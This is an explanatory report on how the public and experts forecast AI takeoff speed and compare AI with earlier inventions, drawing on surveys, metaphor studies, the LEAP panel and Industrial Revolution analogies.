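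Counted from the date of each survey, the halfway point for human-level AI was 2026 in Zhang and Dafoe's combined forecast, 2028 in AIMS and about 2027 in the Future of Life Institute's poll. These dates fall within about two years of each other, although seven years passed between the first survey and the last. American opinion about when takeoff might begin has been fairly consistent, though Public First's results, which were reported by decade, allow a later date.

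There is no such agreement about when the gap would end. The median date for superintelligence was 2028 in AIMS and 2030 in the Future of Life Institute's poll, while Public First's respondents didn't expect AI to reach ten times the human level until some time in the 2040s. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask when superintelligence would arrive, so there is no estimate from before ChatGPT to compare these with. Any error in the superintelligence date carries over in full to the estimated gap.

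### "Never", "not sure" and the last option on the list

AIMS respondents had no way to say they were unsure when superintelligence would arrive. The main AIMS survey shows how this can affect answers, because it asked about sentient AI both with and without a "not sure" option. When the option was available, 38% chose it and 24% said that AI could never be sentient. Only 10% answered "never" when the same people had to guess a number of years without that option. So at least 14% of the sample must have ruled out sentient AI in one question and, in the other, given a date for it or said it already existed. The dates given for superintelligence probably also include many guesses from people who would have preferred not to give one.

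In Sweden, the first question offered only the answers "will" and "will not", and 72% said AI will not come to do all jobs as well as humans. Some of them presumably believe AI will never match humans at every job, but others may have had no opinion and picked the less dramatic answer. The gap can be measured only for people who gave dates for both human-level AI and superintelligence, and they are a minority whose views may be unusual.

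Among people who gave dates, those who expected human-level AI early also tended to expect superintelligence early. The correlation between the two dates was 0.70, the highest for any pair of developments in the survey. A high correlation is compatible with a long gap, since it would be 1 if everyone put superintelligence exactly 30 years after human-level AI. The dates for mass unemployment and superintelligence were also correlated, at 0.51, so part of the pattern is that some people expect everything sooner than others do.

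The longest period Swedish respondents could choose was "more than 20 years". Almost a third of those who expected superintelligence chose it, compared with about a fifth of those who expected AI to do all jobs. Someone who gave that answer to both questions might expect a takeoff lasting anywhere from a week to a century.

Answers given in decades are just as imprecise. Someone who told Public First that AI would match humans in the 2030s and be ten times as smart in the 2040s could mean 2039 and 2040, or 2030 and 2049, so the implied takeoff could last anywhere from about one year to about nineteen. "Ten times as smart" is also hard to picture. If it means a tenfold gain in capability, that is about 3.3 doublings, or one every three years over a decade. This would be a gradual takeoff, and someone who expected it could still think superintelligence was many doublings beyond that.

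### What people answered when asked about the step itself

The Future of Life Institute's poll also asked almost directly about takeoff speed. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, reports in the full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that few Americans think expert-level AI will quickly lead to superhuman AI.

This finding is stronger than it looks because the description of superhuman AI favored a fast takeoff. Respondents read that a superhuman AI could, among other things, design better AI systems, and that many AI researchers think the transition could take only months or even weeks because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Most still doubted that the step would be quick. Some may have been reacting against a claim that sounded extreme, but a more neutral description seems unlikely to have produced more believers in a fast takeoff.

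People interpret "quickly" differently. A respondent who expects expert-level AI in 2027 and superhuman AI in 2030 might call that pace slow, though many specialists would find three years alarmingly short. The direct answer is therefore compatible with the three-year difference in dates.

People may also expect a gap for reasons unrelated to how fast AI can improve. In the same poll, 15% thought that something would prevent expert-level AI and 23% thought that something would prevent superhuman AI. The possible obstacles included government action as well as technical limits. Someone who believes that AI could go from expert to superhuman in a month, but that governments will step in for ten years, would give dates ten years apart. When Bryson Gillette asked about reasons not to build superhuman AI, 64% did count systems improving beyond human intervention as a good one, but people who consider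 that outcome dangerous may still think it unlikely.

The evidence, which comes mainly from this one poll, leans against the idea that most Americans expect a fast takeoff. Only the two AIMS medians of five years point the other way, and they are too fragile to count for much. The most natural reading is that people who expect superintelligence at all expect it a few years to a decade after human-level AI, but no survey has published the figure that would confirm this. The totals also don't rule out a large minority who expect takeoff within a year.

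The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used a better question. It asked AI researchers to assume that human-level AI exists and estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 20% and 80%. People can answer this question even if they have no idea when human-level AI will arrive, and pollsters could ask the public almost the same question.

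## How people describe AI's growth in their own words

Open-ended questions avoid one problem with the polls because they don't give people a prediction to agree with. But few respondents choose to talk about how fast AI will improve. Most describe what AI is, what it does for them or who controls it. Their remarks about growth are scattered through answers on other subjects, and show more about what they think drives AI than about how long they expect anything to take.

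### Thousands of metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They recruited about 1,000 people through Prolific in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". After discarding answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to sort these by meaning into 50 clusters, then merged the clusters by hand into 20 groups, which covered about 90% of the answers.

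The most common answers were a tool and a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). These six groups make up just over half of all answers, and none suggests much about change. Three smaller groups do: a force that will shape the future (5%), a child (4%) and a plant or other living thing (2%). Together they make up about 10% of answers, but this is only a rough guide to how many people described change. One person in the living-things group compared AI to an apple because some apples have bug holes. Another person's comparison to a tsunami that "hit suddenly and spread out fast" was grouped with unexplored realms, presumably because other answers in that group mentioned the ocean.

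This is partly because Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and someone explaining how a car works will describe the engine, whatever they think about the future of cars.

Over the period, people increasingly compared AI to a person. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it", and the share that did rose by 34%. Assistants, teachers, friends, robots, children and gods became more common, while computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers (things that combine existing material) became less common. Of the three groups that bear on growth, only child metaphors clearly became more common. The metaphors also became 41% warmer but scored 8% lower for competence. AI models were far better in 2024 than in early 2023, so people weren't simply responding to how capable AI had become.

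Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to mention robots and genies, while men more often mentioned teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white respondents chose gods and genies more often than white respondents, who more often chose search engines. People under 38 were more likely than older respondents to compare AI to a child. Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative, but about two-thirds of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. People aged 65 and over never made up more than 2.7% of a month's respondents, so the sample provides little evidence about them.

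### How rarely speed comes up

A broader question produced much the same result in Britain. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, by the communications consultancy Diffusion, reports a December 2025 survey in which 2,911 adults explained AI to an imaginary friend, including "what it might mean for us all". That wording invites people to talk about the future, but 24% of the answers described AI as a brain, mind or body and 22% as a machine. Only 2.3% used the language of a journey, and almost nobody mentioned a race. In a separate collection of 465 figures of speech from politicians, executives, officials and academics, about 19% were journeys and 6% were races. The collection is small, but the wide gap suggests that people who work on AI policy talk about AI as something in motion far more often than the public does.

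Interviewers who ask directly about the future don't necessarily hear much about pace either. Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators*, a study led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They planned to ask everyone what AI would be able to do in the future and how long that would take, but both groups' answers centred on ethics and humanness, the traits that set people apart from other intelligent actors. When ethics came up, people tended to treat AI as something that humans make and use. The two groups expressed similar views in slightly different ways. Of the 25 members of the public, 20 had degrees and none was over 59, so the interviews are better evidence of what ideas people have than of how common those ideas are.

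In 2025, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* asked people who had rated AI's risks or benefits as high or low for their main reason. The 57% who rated the risks as high most often worried that AI would weaken human abilities and connections (27%). Another 18% named its effect on accurate information, and 17%, or just under 10% of all adults, named people's ability to control it. Of the 25% who rated the benefits as high, 41% named efficiency, and 23% named expanded human and technological abilities, such as faster progress in science and medicine. Some of these people expect AI to speed up research, but they give examples like medical diagnosis, whereas an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up research on AI.

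### Tools, which improve when people improve them

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,263 British adults who had opted in. YouGov says the group does not represent the country. More than half talked about everyday productivity. One man compared AI to a calculator. He said he could add up by hand, but a calculator made it easier, and the value of his work lay in the end product. A respondent in a study by Cheng and colleagues compared AI to a car engine, because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it".

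People who think like this see growth as coming from outside the machine. Companies improve the product and users learn to get more from it, at the speed of ordinary product development. They expect growth to stop when the money runs out or the tool does its job well enough. Mechanical calculators beat nearly everyone at arithmetic but could never do anything else, so someone with this view can accept that AI will outperform people at one task after another without expecting a takeoff.

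In an online discussion of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, one participant pointed out that Google was already using AI to help design the chips that run its AI, with people still involved. The participant thought this would one day look like an early, mediocre kind of self-improvement. This view fits Christiano's side of the debate, and someone could hold it while still thinking of AI as a tool, since tools can help make better tools.

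### Children, trees and a bonsai

In the child metaphors, AI grows because it learns. One person called it a toddler, "still very young", who would grow older. Another called it a fast-developing child who was "learning at an incredible speed". It is less clear what limits the growth. Children learn quickly, then more slowly, and usually end up with abilities close to their parents'. Taken strictly, the comparison implies that AI will progress rapidly towards the human level and then plateau, which would mean a short timeline and no takeoff. But the person who imagined a mother whose child grows up to be president clearly expected the child to outdo her.

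Good's baby Newton was also a child, but it went on to design a better machine. Children don't grow up to redesign the human brain, and in the examples that Cheng and colleagues published, nobody who compared AI to a child mentioned a similar step. Without that step, the comparison can illustrate learning but not an intelligence explosion.

Plants have no obvious adult size, and one respondent compared AI to a tree of knowledge that was "continuously growing". Another chose a bonsai, which people train and prune, and which "cannot grow outside of" its pot. The bonsai comparison is unusually complete because it includes both a physical limit on AI's growth and a person controlling it. The gardener's control depends on slow growth, since someone who prunes once a month can manage a tree that grows a few centimetres a year but not one that doubles in size every day.

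### Forces nobody steers

Other people describe AI as something already moving too fast to stop. One of Cheng and colleagues' respondents called it "a runaway train" that carries useful materials across the world but might crash into towns and blow them up. A man in his sixties told Pew Research Center that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". The political strategy firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). A few volunteered that even the people building AI didn't seem to feel in control. Some said it was too late to stop AI from taking jobs, though they said this just after hearing an executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years.

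In these answers, "runaway" means that nobody can slow AI down, whereas specialists often use the word for growth that feeds on itself. AI could be runaway in the first sense without speeding up its own development. When respondents name a cause, they tend to blame institutions. A woman in south-east England told YouGov's interviewer that the field was "blind pushing ahead" and warned against greed posing as innovation. If companies and weak governments are the problem, regulation could in principle slow AI down.

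The man who spoke to Pew Research Center was comparing the speed of AI with the speed of the law. His worry is close to the usual definition of a fast takeoff, but it doesn't imply that he expects takeoff to take only months. If legislators need fifteen years to agree on anything, even a ten-year takeoff is too fast for them.

A few people described AI changing itself. One respondent compared it to the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, because it would "learn and evolve itself into being something that eventually controls everything". Another compared it to the Antichrist, describing a friend that people would love until it surpassed them and became their overlord. Both used the word "eventually" without indicating how long the process would take.

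Runaway AI also came up in Diffusion's focus groups, which had 48 participants. The researchers traced how participants got from concrete subjects to the values they cared about. One path started with ChatGPT and robots, went through "machines outrunning us" and dread, and ended with a loss of control over their own lives. People who talked this way tended to think that nobody would act or that it was too late. The label "machines outrunning us" is the researchers' own, and it implies that machines are going faster than people but not necessarily that they are still accelerating.

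### Sudden from the outside

Gradual progress can still shock the public. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* reports three American focus groups on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). One participant thought they could spot a deepfake, but only "until I can't". If fakes improved by the same small amount every month, the participant would notice little until the month they could no longer spot them. Yudkowsky's example of the AI with a tripling IQ relies on the same effect.

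Secrecy can have a similar result. In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Christiano, one participant argued that the Go-playing program AlphaGo might well have improved step by step inside DeepMind, even though it seemed to everyone else to come from nowhere. The tsunami respondent may have had this kind of experience. They used the past tense, and ChatGPT had reached the public at most two years earlier, so they were probably describing how quickly AI spread. A man in Scotland also mentioned a tsunami to YouGov's interviewer, but mainly to make a point about scale, intensity and control. He said he enjoyed drinking water but didn't want a wall of it coming towards his house.

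### Fads, ceilings and plugs

Some people expect the growth to stop. One of Cheng and colleagues' respondents called AI a "tech fad", though one with some useful applications in the coming years. In a fad, excitement and money drive the growth, which ends when people move on to something else. Calling AI a fad is mainly a forecast about diffusion, since researchers could keep improving AI after it went out of fashion, though probably with less money.

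Another respondent expected AI to be limited by its makers. They wrote that the goal is a perfect thinking machine, or at least one "as perfect as imperfect humans can create". Good's argument for an intelligence explosion directly counters this view. The limit holds only if people can't build a machine that designs machines better than they do, or if each later step is too small or too difficult to matter.

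Participants in the online discussion argued over physical limits. One pointed out that transistors can't shrink forever, so chips must eventually stop improving. Another replied that engineers have often gotten around apparent laws of nature, citing light microscopes that resolve details once thought too small for light to show. A third accepted the example but said such tricks don't scale, since no microscope using visible light comes close to seeing inside an atomic nucleus. All three could be right, because a limit can exist even if engineers get past the apparent one. The size of a takeoff depends on how much room for improvement is left, which none of them could estimate.

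Some people think AI could be stopped by cutting its power. In one focus group, a participant called Freya responded to the idea of losing control by saying that people could "pull the plug out and it's gone". Diffusion played survey respondents a message about preventing runaway risks and had them turn a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found it. The average was 54 after ten seconds, compared with 61 to 63 for four other messages on AI policy. It reached 66 by the end, still the lowest of the five. Most groups rated the message higher after they had thought about it.

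Unplugging AI works if someone can find and switch off the machines it runs on, and decides to in time. A takeoff lasting years would give people many chances to do this, though switching AI off would become more disruptive as hospitals and businesses came to rely on it. In a takeoff lasting hours, people might not know there was a decision to make. Freya's confidence makes most sense if she expects a gradual takeoff or none, but she may just have been thinking of the AI she already used.

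### The past events people reach for

Nobody in these studies had to compare AI with history, and some people did so anyway.

| Compared AI to | Recorded by | What they took from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's light bulb | Cheng and colleagues | AI will transform society and how people live |
| Smartphones | Cheng and colleagues | Amazing abilities, but people become lazier |
| The internet | Cheng and colleagues | People can use it for good or evil |
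| Push-button homes, as imagined in the 1950s | Cheng and colleagues | Automation and easy access to information |
| Nuclear weapons | YouGov | Too destructive to leave to private companies |
| The year 2000 | Diffusion | Warnings about AI are scaremongering |

Another respondent to Cheng and colleagues wrote only that AI "is the industrial revolution". None of these people mentioned how long the earlier change took. Smartphones spread in roughly a decade and steam power over several generations, so people who choose these analogies may have very different speeds in mind, or none at all. The man who brought up nuclear weapons was making a point about ownership and did not mention how quickly a chain reaction grows.

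A participant responded to the message about runaway risks by recalling the year 2000 problem as a false alarm. Many people had feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999, but few serious failures followed. However, programmers had spent years repairing the software, and they knew the cause of the problem and the exact deadline, whereas nobody knows when a takeoff would begin.

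### One worker, a thousand garments

A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Christiano gave a fuller version of the industrial comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, one person made one garment a day. Afterwards, one person with machines made a thousand, and wages rose. The participant argued that AI could also make the economy grow enormously while people kept their jobs and governments carried on. People in such discussions know more about takeoff than most of the public, but the reasoning is easy to follow without any knowledge of AI.

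The figure of a thousand describes how much growth happens, not how fast. It equals almost exactly ten doublings, which is about 7% growth a year over a century, one doubling a year over a decade, or one doubling about every five weeks over a single year. The comparison with mechanisation feels gradual because people know that mechanisation took a long time, but a similarly slow pace for AI is a separate assumption.

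The argument also assumes that a person still does some of the work. If each garment once took a full day's work and a worker must still spend a thousandth of a day on it, or about 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift, that worker can't finish more than 1,000 garments a day, however fast the machines run. In general, if people must still do a share *s* of the original work, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*. If the human share falls to a ten-thousandth, the limit rises to 10,000. If it falls to zero, human labour no longer limits output, though materials, energy and demand still might. Another participant noted that AI could take over novels, music and computer code without expensive robots, so the limit would probably rise much sooner for some kinds of work than for others.

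Making a thousand times as many garments also gives engineers little direct help in designing a better sewing machine, whereas AI research produces better AI. If one researcher with AI could make a thousand times as many improvements as before, those improvements would go into the system that helps make the next ones. Applied to AI research, the sewing machine comparison therefore describes the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, even if a human researcher is still involved.

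The participant who made the garment argument accepted that it might not hold if machines could do everything people can. By most definitions, takeoff begins at that point.

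## How people rank AI against earlier inventions

Three organisations have asked Americans directly how AI compares with earlier inventions. The answers range from the smartphone to the Industrial Revolution, depending partly on which inventions the question includes.

### Bigger than the internet, by a small majority

In June 2025 Gallup asked American adults how AI's impact on society would compare with that of five earlier technologies. Gallup's *AI* gives the share who expected AI to have the larger impact:

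| Compared with | Share expecting AI to have more impact |
|---|---|
| Robotics | 66% |
| The smartphone | 59% |
| The computer | 57% |
| The internet | 56% |
| The telephone | 52% |

The public presumably ranks an invention higher if fewer people expect AI to outdo it, which puts the telephone at the top. That is odd, because Gallup describes the comparison as being with the telephone's impact "when it was introduced", and very few people owned one in the 1870s. The computer made both the internet and the smartphone possible, so anyone who counts its later effects should rank it above both, yet the figures for the three are within three points of each other. Many respondents probably had a general sense that AI will be very big and applied it to each invention in turn.

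The list also starts with the telephone, so it leaves out steam power, electricity and the printing press. Someone who expects AI to matter more than the internet may still think it will matter much less than electricity.

In the same survey, 49% called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", and another 49% called it very different from what came before. These figures don't show how many people expect a break with history, because Gallup attached a second claim to each answer. The first answer also said that humans will learn to use AI to improve their lives and society, and the second that AI threatens to harm them. Neither answer suited people who thought AI was unprecedented and wonderful, or an ordinary invention that would do a lot of damage.

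Of people who used generative AI every day, 71% called it the latest in a long line, compared with 35% of those who never used it. There is no obvious reason why using a chatbot would make someone so much less likely to think it historically new, but people who like it would understandably use it more. The even split probably reflects people's hopes and fears about AI more than whether they expect a break with history.

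The two sets of answers are compatible, since an invention can belong to a series and still be the largest in it. Because 49% and 59% add up to 108%, at least 8% of respondents must have both called AI the latest in a long line and expected it to outdo the smartphone.

### Level with the smartphone

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people to compare AI with steam power and electricity, the smartphone, and the digital camera. The median respondent ranked AI equal to the smartphone.

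This seems to contradict Gallup's finding that 59% of people expect AI to outdo the smartphone. Searchlight's median respondent ranked AI level with the smartphone, so at most half can have ranked it higher. The two surveys therefore differ by at least nine points, but the gap may not be much larger. The median would have been the same if 49% of Searchlight's respondents had ranked AI above the smartphone, 10% level with it and 41% below. Changes in wording have moved YouGov's results on AI by around 30 points, so they could easily account for a nine-point gap.

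The inventions offered for comparison probably explain some of the difference. Someone comparing AI with the smartphone alone can say that AI will be bigger. When electricity is also an option, someone who expects AI to be bigger than the smartphone but much smaller than electricity may choose the smartphone. The smartphone is also the middle of the three options, and people who are unsure often choose the middle. If Searchlight had used the printing press instead of the digital camera, some of the same people might have ranked AI higher.

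Gallup asked about AI's impact, which can be good or bad, while Searchlight asked about its importance, which may suggest an achievement. In Gallup's survey, 64% planned to avoid using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. These people can easily agree that AI will have a huge impact, but may be reluctant to call it more important than their phones.

### A Richter scale for technology

Both surveys used a short list of inventions with no agreed distance between them. The statistician Nate Silver tried to supply one in the 2024 book *On the Edge*, with a ten-level Technological Richter Scale modelled on the scale for earthquakes. Each level stands for roughly ten times the impact of the level below, and inventions at each level are about ten times rarer. (For real earthquakes, one step means ten times as much ground motion and about 32 times as much energy.)

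The blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's description of every level. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower. Level 2 is an idea that someone uses but never spreads, such as a family's way of brining chicken. At level 3 the inventor patents the idea or builds a prototype, and at level 4 somebody pays for it. The forecasting panel LEAP uses only the upper six levels:

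| Level | Meaning | LEAP's examples | Other examples from Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sells well and matters within its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Technology of the year, which disrupts its own field and has some effects beyond it | The video recorder | Post-it notes |
| 7 | Technology of the decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards, social media | |
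| 8 | Technology of the century, which disrupts society broadly | Electricity, cars | The internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium, which changes the course of history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | Fire, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Starts a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

People disagree about where inventions belong. Silver also puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at level 7. When thezvi ran a poll comparing it with several level 6 inventions, the blockchain lost so badly that thezvi lowered it to a low 6 at best. In a similar poll, electricity easily beat cars and the internet, although all three are at level 8. Two people who both put AI at level 8 may therefore have different amounts of change in mind.

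LEAP's choice of examples may also have affected the answers. Silver puts the internet at level 8, but LEAP left it out, so respondents who expected AI to be about as big as the internet had to decide whether that was closer to social media, at level 7, or to electricity. At level 10, Silver includes a technological singularity. LEAP's example for that level was the rise of humans, so respondents had to make the connection with superintelligence themselves.

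### What LEAP's participants expected by 2040

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports what participants said in summer 2025 about AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. Each person divided 100% between the six levels of impact. Over its first three surveys, LEAP had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier research, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, so these answers are probably more considered than most poll results, though keen volunteers may not think like everyone else.

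| AI is at least a … by 2040 | Experts | Public | Equal chance for every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century | 63% | 43% | 50% |
| Technology of the millennium | 32% | 22% | 33% |

The last column shows what someone with no opinion would answer if they spread probability evenly across the six levels. The experts' 32% for another Industrial Revolution is almost exactly what an even spread produces, so it is a less bold forecast than it sounds. The experts differed from an even spread mainly at the bottom, where they gave levels 5 and 6 a combined 16% instead of 33%. The public gave both thresholds a lower probability than an even spread would.

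On average, experts give AI a 63% chance of reaching level 8, while the public gives it 43%. But the two groups nearly agree on how likely AI is to reach level 9 if it reaches level 8. That chance is about 51% for both (32% divided by 63% for experts, and 22% divided by 43% for the public). These are ratios of group averages, so individuals may hold quite different views, but the public's doubts seem to be about whether AI will match electricity at all.

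LEAP's public group leaned towards level 7, which fits Searchlight's result if smartphones belong near social media. On average, the group gave AI a 43% chance of reaching level 8 or higher. That can be consistent with Gallup's finding that 56% expect AI to outdo the internet, which Silver's list puts at level 8, because the 56% is a share of people rather than an average probability. If 56% of people gave AI a 60% chance of reaching at least level 8 and everyone else gave it 21%, the average would be 43%. Gallup also set no deadline.

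Because LEAP asked about AI's "net impact", someone who expected AI to cure most diseases and also cause terrible wars might subtract one from the other and choose a modest level. LEAP will never score these forecasts, because no measurement could settle which level AI has reached. Participants could win prizes for their written reasons on this question, but not for accuracy.

### From probabilities to an expected level

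A set of six probabilities is awkward to compare over time, so the Forecasting Research Institute also reports an expected level. To calculate it, multiply each level by its probability and add the results. In spring 2026 experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for the lower levels. The split of that 30% below is invented, chosen to reproduce the experts' reported mean:

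| Level | Probability | Level × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.36 |
| 7 | 22% | 1.54 |
| 8 | 35% | 2.80 |
| 9 | 24% | 2.16 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.10 |
| Total | 100% | 8.06 |

Expected levels rose in all three groups between the two surveys. The means cover only people who answered both, so the rise doesn't come from new people joining the panel.

| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
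|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

If each level means ten times the impact, a rise of 0.20 levels is an increase in impact of about 58%, since 10 to the power of 0.20 is 1.58. The superforecasters' increase would be about 145%, and the public's about 17%. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

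Individual answers changed much more than these averages. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. One level is the difference between, for example, social media and electricity. Given that much individual change, a shift of 0.07 in the public's average hardly counts as a change of opinion.

An expected level also understates the expected impact, because the scale is logarithmic. If a level 8 technology has an impact of 1, level 7 has an impact of 0.1, level 9 has 10 and level 10 has 100. With the probabilities in the worked example, the average impact is about 13.8, which corresponds to level 9.1. Four-fifths of that comes from the 11% chance of level 10. An expert can therefore think AI will most likely resemble electricity, even though most of the expected impact comes from the less likely case where AI alters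 the fate of the planet.

### Why participants chose high or low levels

When LEAP asked participants to explain their forecasts, many who chose high levels argued that intelligence is unlike anything earlier inventions supplied. One suggested that AI could give ordinary people intelligence, as the printing press gave them information. Another thought that AI might force societies into a new economic system by replacing human labour in most fields, just as the Industrial Revolution helped to bring in capitalism, and that this would put AI at level 9.

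One expert answered that "AI will modify AI", which is the main argument for an intelligence explosion. The expert expected improvement to speed up further once this happened, and added that 2040 is a long time away in technological terms. Another expert objected that natural growth, such as bacterial growth, follows an S-curve, while the upper levels would need sustained exponential growth, though this doesn't show that AI would level off below level 10.

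Low forecasters were also more likely to see today's AI as an extension of the internet, around level 5 or 6. One called it a "super-Google search" that still depends on the data people have given it. Many high forecasters thought AI had already reached level 7, so the two groups disagreed about AI's current level as well as how much it would progress.

The main argument for low levels was that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy would hold AI back. One participant compared the economy to shipping. If world trade grew dramatically, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now, and there may be thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up. The garment worker in the previous section faces the same problem.

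Others disagreed about diffusion. High forecasters pointed out that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. A low forecaster replied with some history, estimating that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and computers about 25. The internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives these dates for AI:

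| If AI spreads like | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The integrated circuit | 15 | 2037 |
| The computer | 25 | 2047 |
| The internet | 25 to 30 | 2047 to 2052 |

Only the first date falls before LEAP's deadline. A person who believed AI would eventually matter as much as the computer could reasonably give it a low level for 2040 because there wouldn't be enough time. The comparison also depends on when AI is considered to have started. One expert described AI as finally taking off from a runway "stretching back 50 years", and by that count it has already had longer than any technology in the table.

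### What size can reveal about speed

The size of a change doesn't indicate its speed, so the comparisons of AI with the smartphone that people gave Gallup and Searchlight don't show how fast they expected AI to have its effect. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted both size and speed in a remark quoted by Murphy and colleagues, saying that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". On Silver's scale, ten times the Industrial Revolution is level 10. If the Industrial Revolution took 80 years, a change ten times faster would take eight.

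LEAP's deadline brings time into the question, but mixes it with size. Consider four people who each answer consistently:

| What the person expects | Eventual level | Level by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matters about as much as social media, then stalls | 7 | 7 |
| Another Industrial Revolution, spread over 80 years | 9 | About 6.6 |
| Human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a week later | 10 | Perhaps 7 or 8 |
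| Human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later | 10 | Close to 10 |

The second person expects far more from AI than the first but gives a lower answer. The 6.6 assumes that AI was at level 6 in 2025 and that its impact grows by the same percentage every year until it reaches level 9 in 2105. That is three levels in 80 years, or a little over half a level in the 15 years to 2040. If AI's impact grew by the same *amount* every year instead, almost a fifth of the total increase would happen by 2040, putting AI at about level 8.3. Most new technologies spread slowly at first, so 6.6 is probably closer to what someone expecting an 80-year revolution should say.

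The third person expects the fastest takeoff in the table but gives a middling answer, because that takeoff starts after 2040. The fourth expects a gradual takeoff and gives the highest answer. A low level for 2040 can therefore mean that someone expects AI to have little effect, to arrive late, to improve slowly or to spread slowly. LEAP's public respondents gave lower levels than experts and also expected less progress on most of the other questions, but these results don't show which explanation is right.

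High answers are more informative. Anyone who is confident that AI will reach level 10 by 2040, and who thinks it would get there through superintelligence, must expect the whole takeoff to happen between now and then. That rules out a takeoff lasting several decades, but it could still last anywhere from an hour to more than ten years.

The probabilities for levels 9 and 10 may be another clue. thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards, because AI that powerful would probably lead to superintelligence. On that view, AI would be at level 9 at the end of 2040 only if it had reached that level shortly before. Suppose AI is equally likely to reach level 9 in any of the 15 years before that deadline, and then always takes *L* years to reach level 10, where *L* is no more than 15. If AI reaches level 9 by the deadline, the chance that it is still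 there at the deadline is *L*/15, or about 7% if *L* is one year.

In spring 2026 experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies a 69% chance (24/35) that AI would still be at level 9 if it had reached at least that level. In this simple model, the step from level 9 to level 10 would take about ten years. The step could be shorter if AI were more likely to reach level 9 close to 2040. Some experts may also expect AI to stay at level 9 indefinitely, or society to take years to feel the effects of an existing superintelligence. But their forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that a second Industrial Revolution would turn into something far bigger within a year.

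## The Industrial Revolution as a model of takeoff

The Industrial Revolution is probably the past event people most often compare with AI. Most people know roughly that machines took over work people had done by hand, that many workers suffered, and that the countries that industrialised ended up far richer. But it took several generations, so it is an odd model for an AI takeoff that might take a decade or a week.

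### What each part stands for

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution point by point. Factories absorbed the tasks of artisans, and AI absorbs tasks like translating, drafting and programming. A factory cost a lot to build, but spreading that cost over an enormous output made each item cheap. An AI model likewise costs a lot to train but very little to run for each additional answer. Producers in the middle of the market lost out because buyers chose either cheap factory goods or luxury ones, and Makrehchi expects the same for middling knowledge work. People in the nineteenth century fought over who owned the factories, and the equivalent issue today is who owns the computing power, data and platforms.

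The time people had to adapt to the Industrial Revolution has no fixed equivalent for AI. Under Makrehchi's test, history remains a fair guide if labour markets, schools and the law adjust to AI within years, but not if AI overwhelms them within months. That is close to the difference between a gradual and a fast takeoff, so anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution to show that people will have time to adapt is assuming the conclusion.

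It is also unclear whether AI corresponds to the steam engine or to the Industrial Revolution as a whole. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) repeats a popular description of AI as a "steam engine of the mind", which does for thinking what steam did for muscle. It also ranks AI as the third great transformation in history, after farming and industry. These claims are very different because the steam engine was one machine among many, whereas the Industrial Revolution was a century of change in how people worked, traded and invented.

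### Who makes the comparison, and why

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses the Industrial Revolution to urge people to prepare for AI quickly. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he repeated the prediction that AI will be "ten times bigger, ten times faster" than the Industrial Revolution and warned that society doesn't have long to get ready. He also complained that economists keep asking where AI shows up in GDP when they should be planning for what comes next.

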